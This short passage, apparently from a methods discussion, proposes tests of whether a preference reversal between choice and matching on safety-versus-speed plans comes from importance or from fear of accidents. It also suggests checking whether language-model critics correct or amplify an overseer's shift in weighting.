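If importance causes the effect, A should do better in choice than in matching when the instructions put safety first, and worse when they put speed first. If A does better in choice under both instructions, the cause is more likely something about accident risk itself, such as the fear it arouses. The researchers could also ask language models the same questions, showing the plans in both orders, to find out whether AI critics would correct an overseer's shift in weight or add to it.
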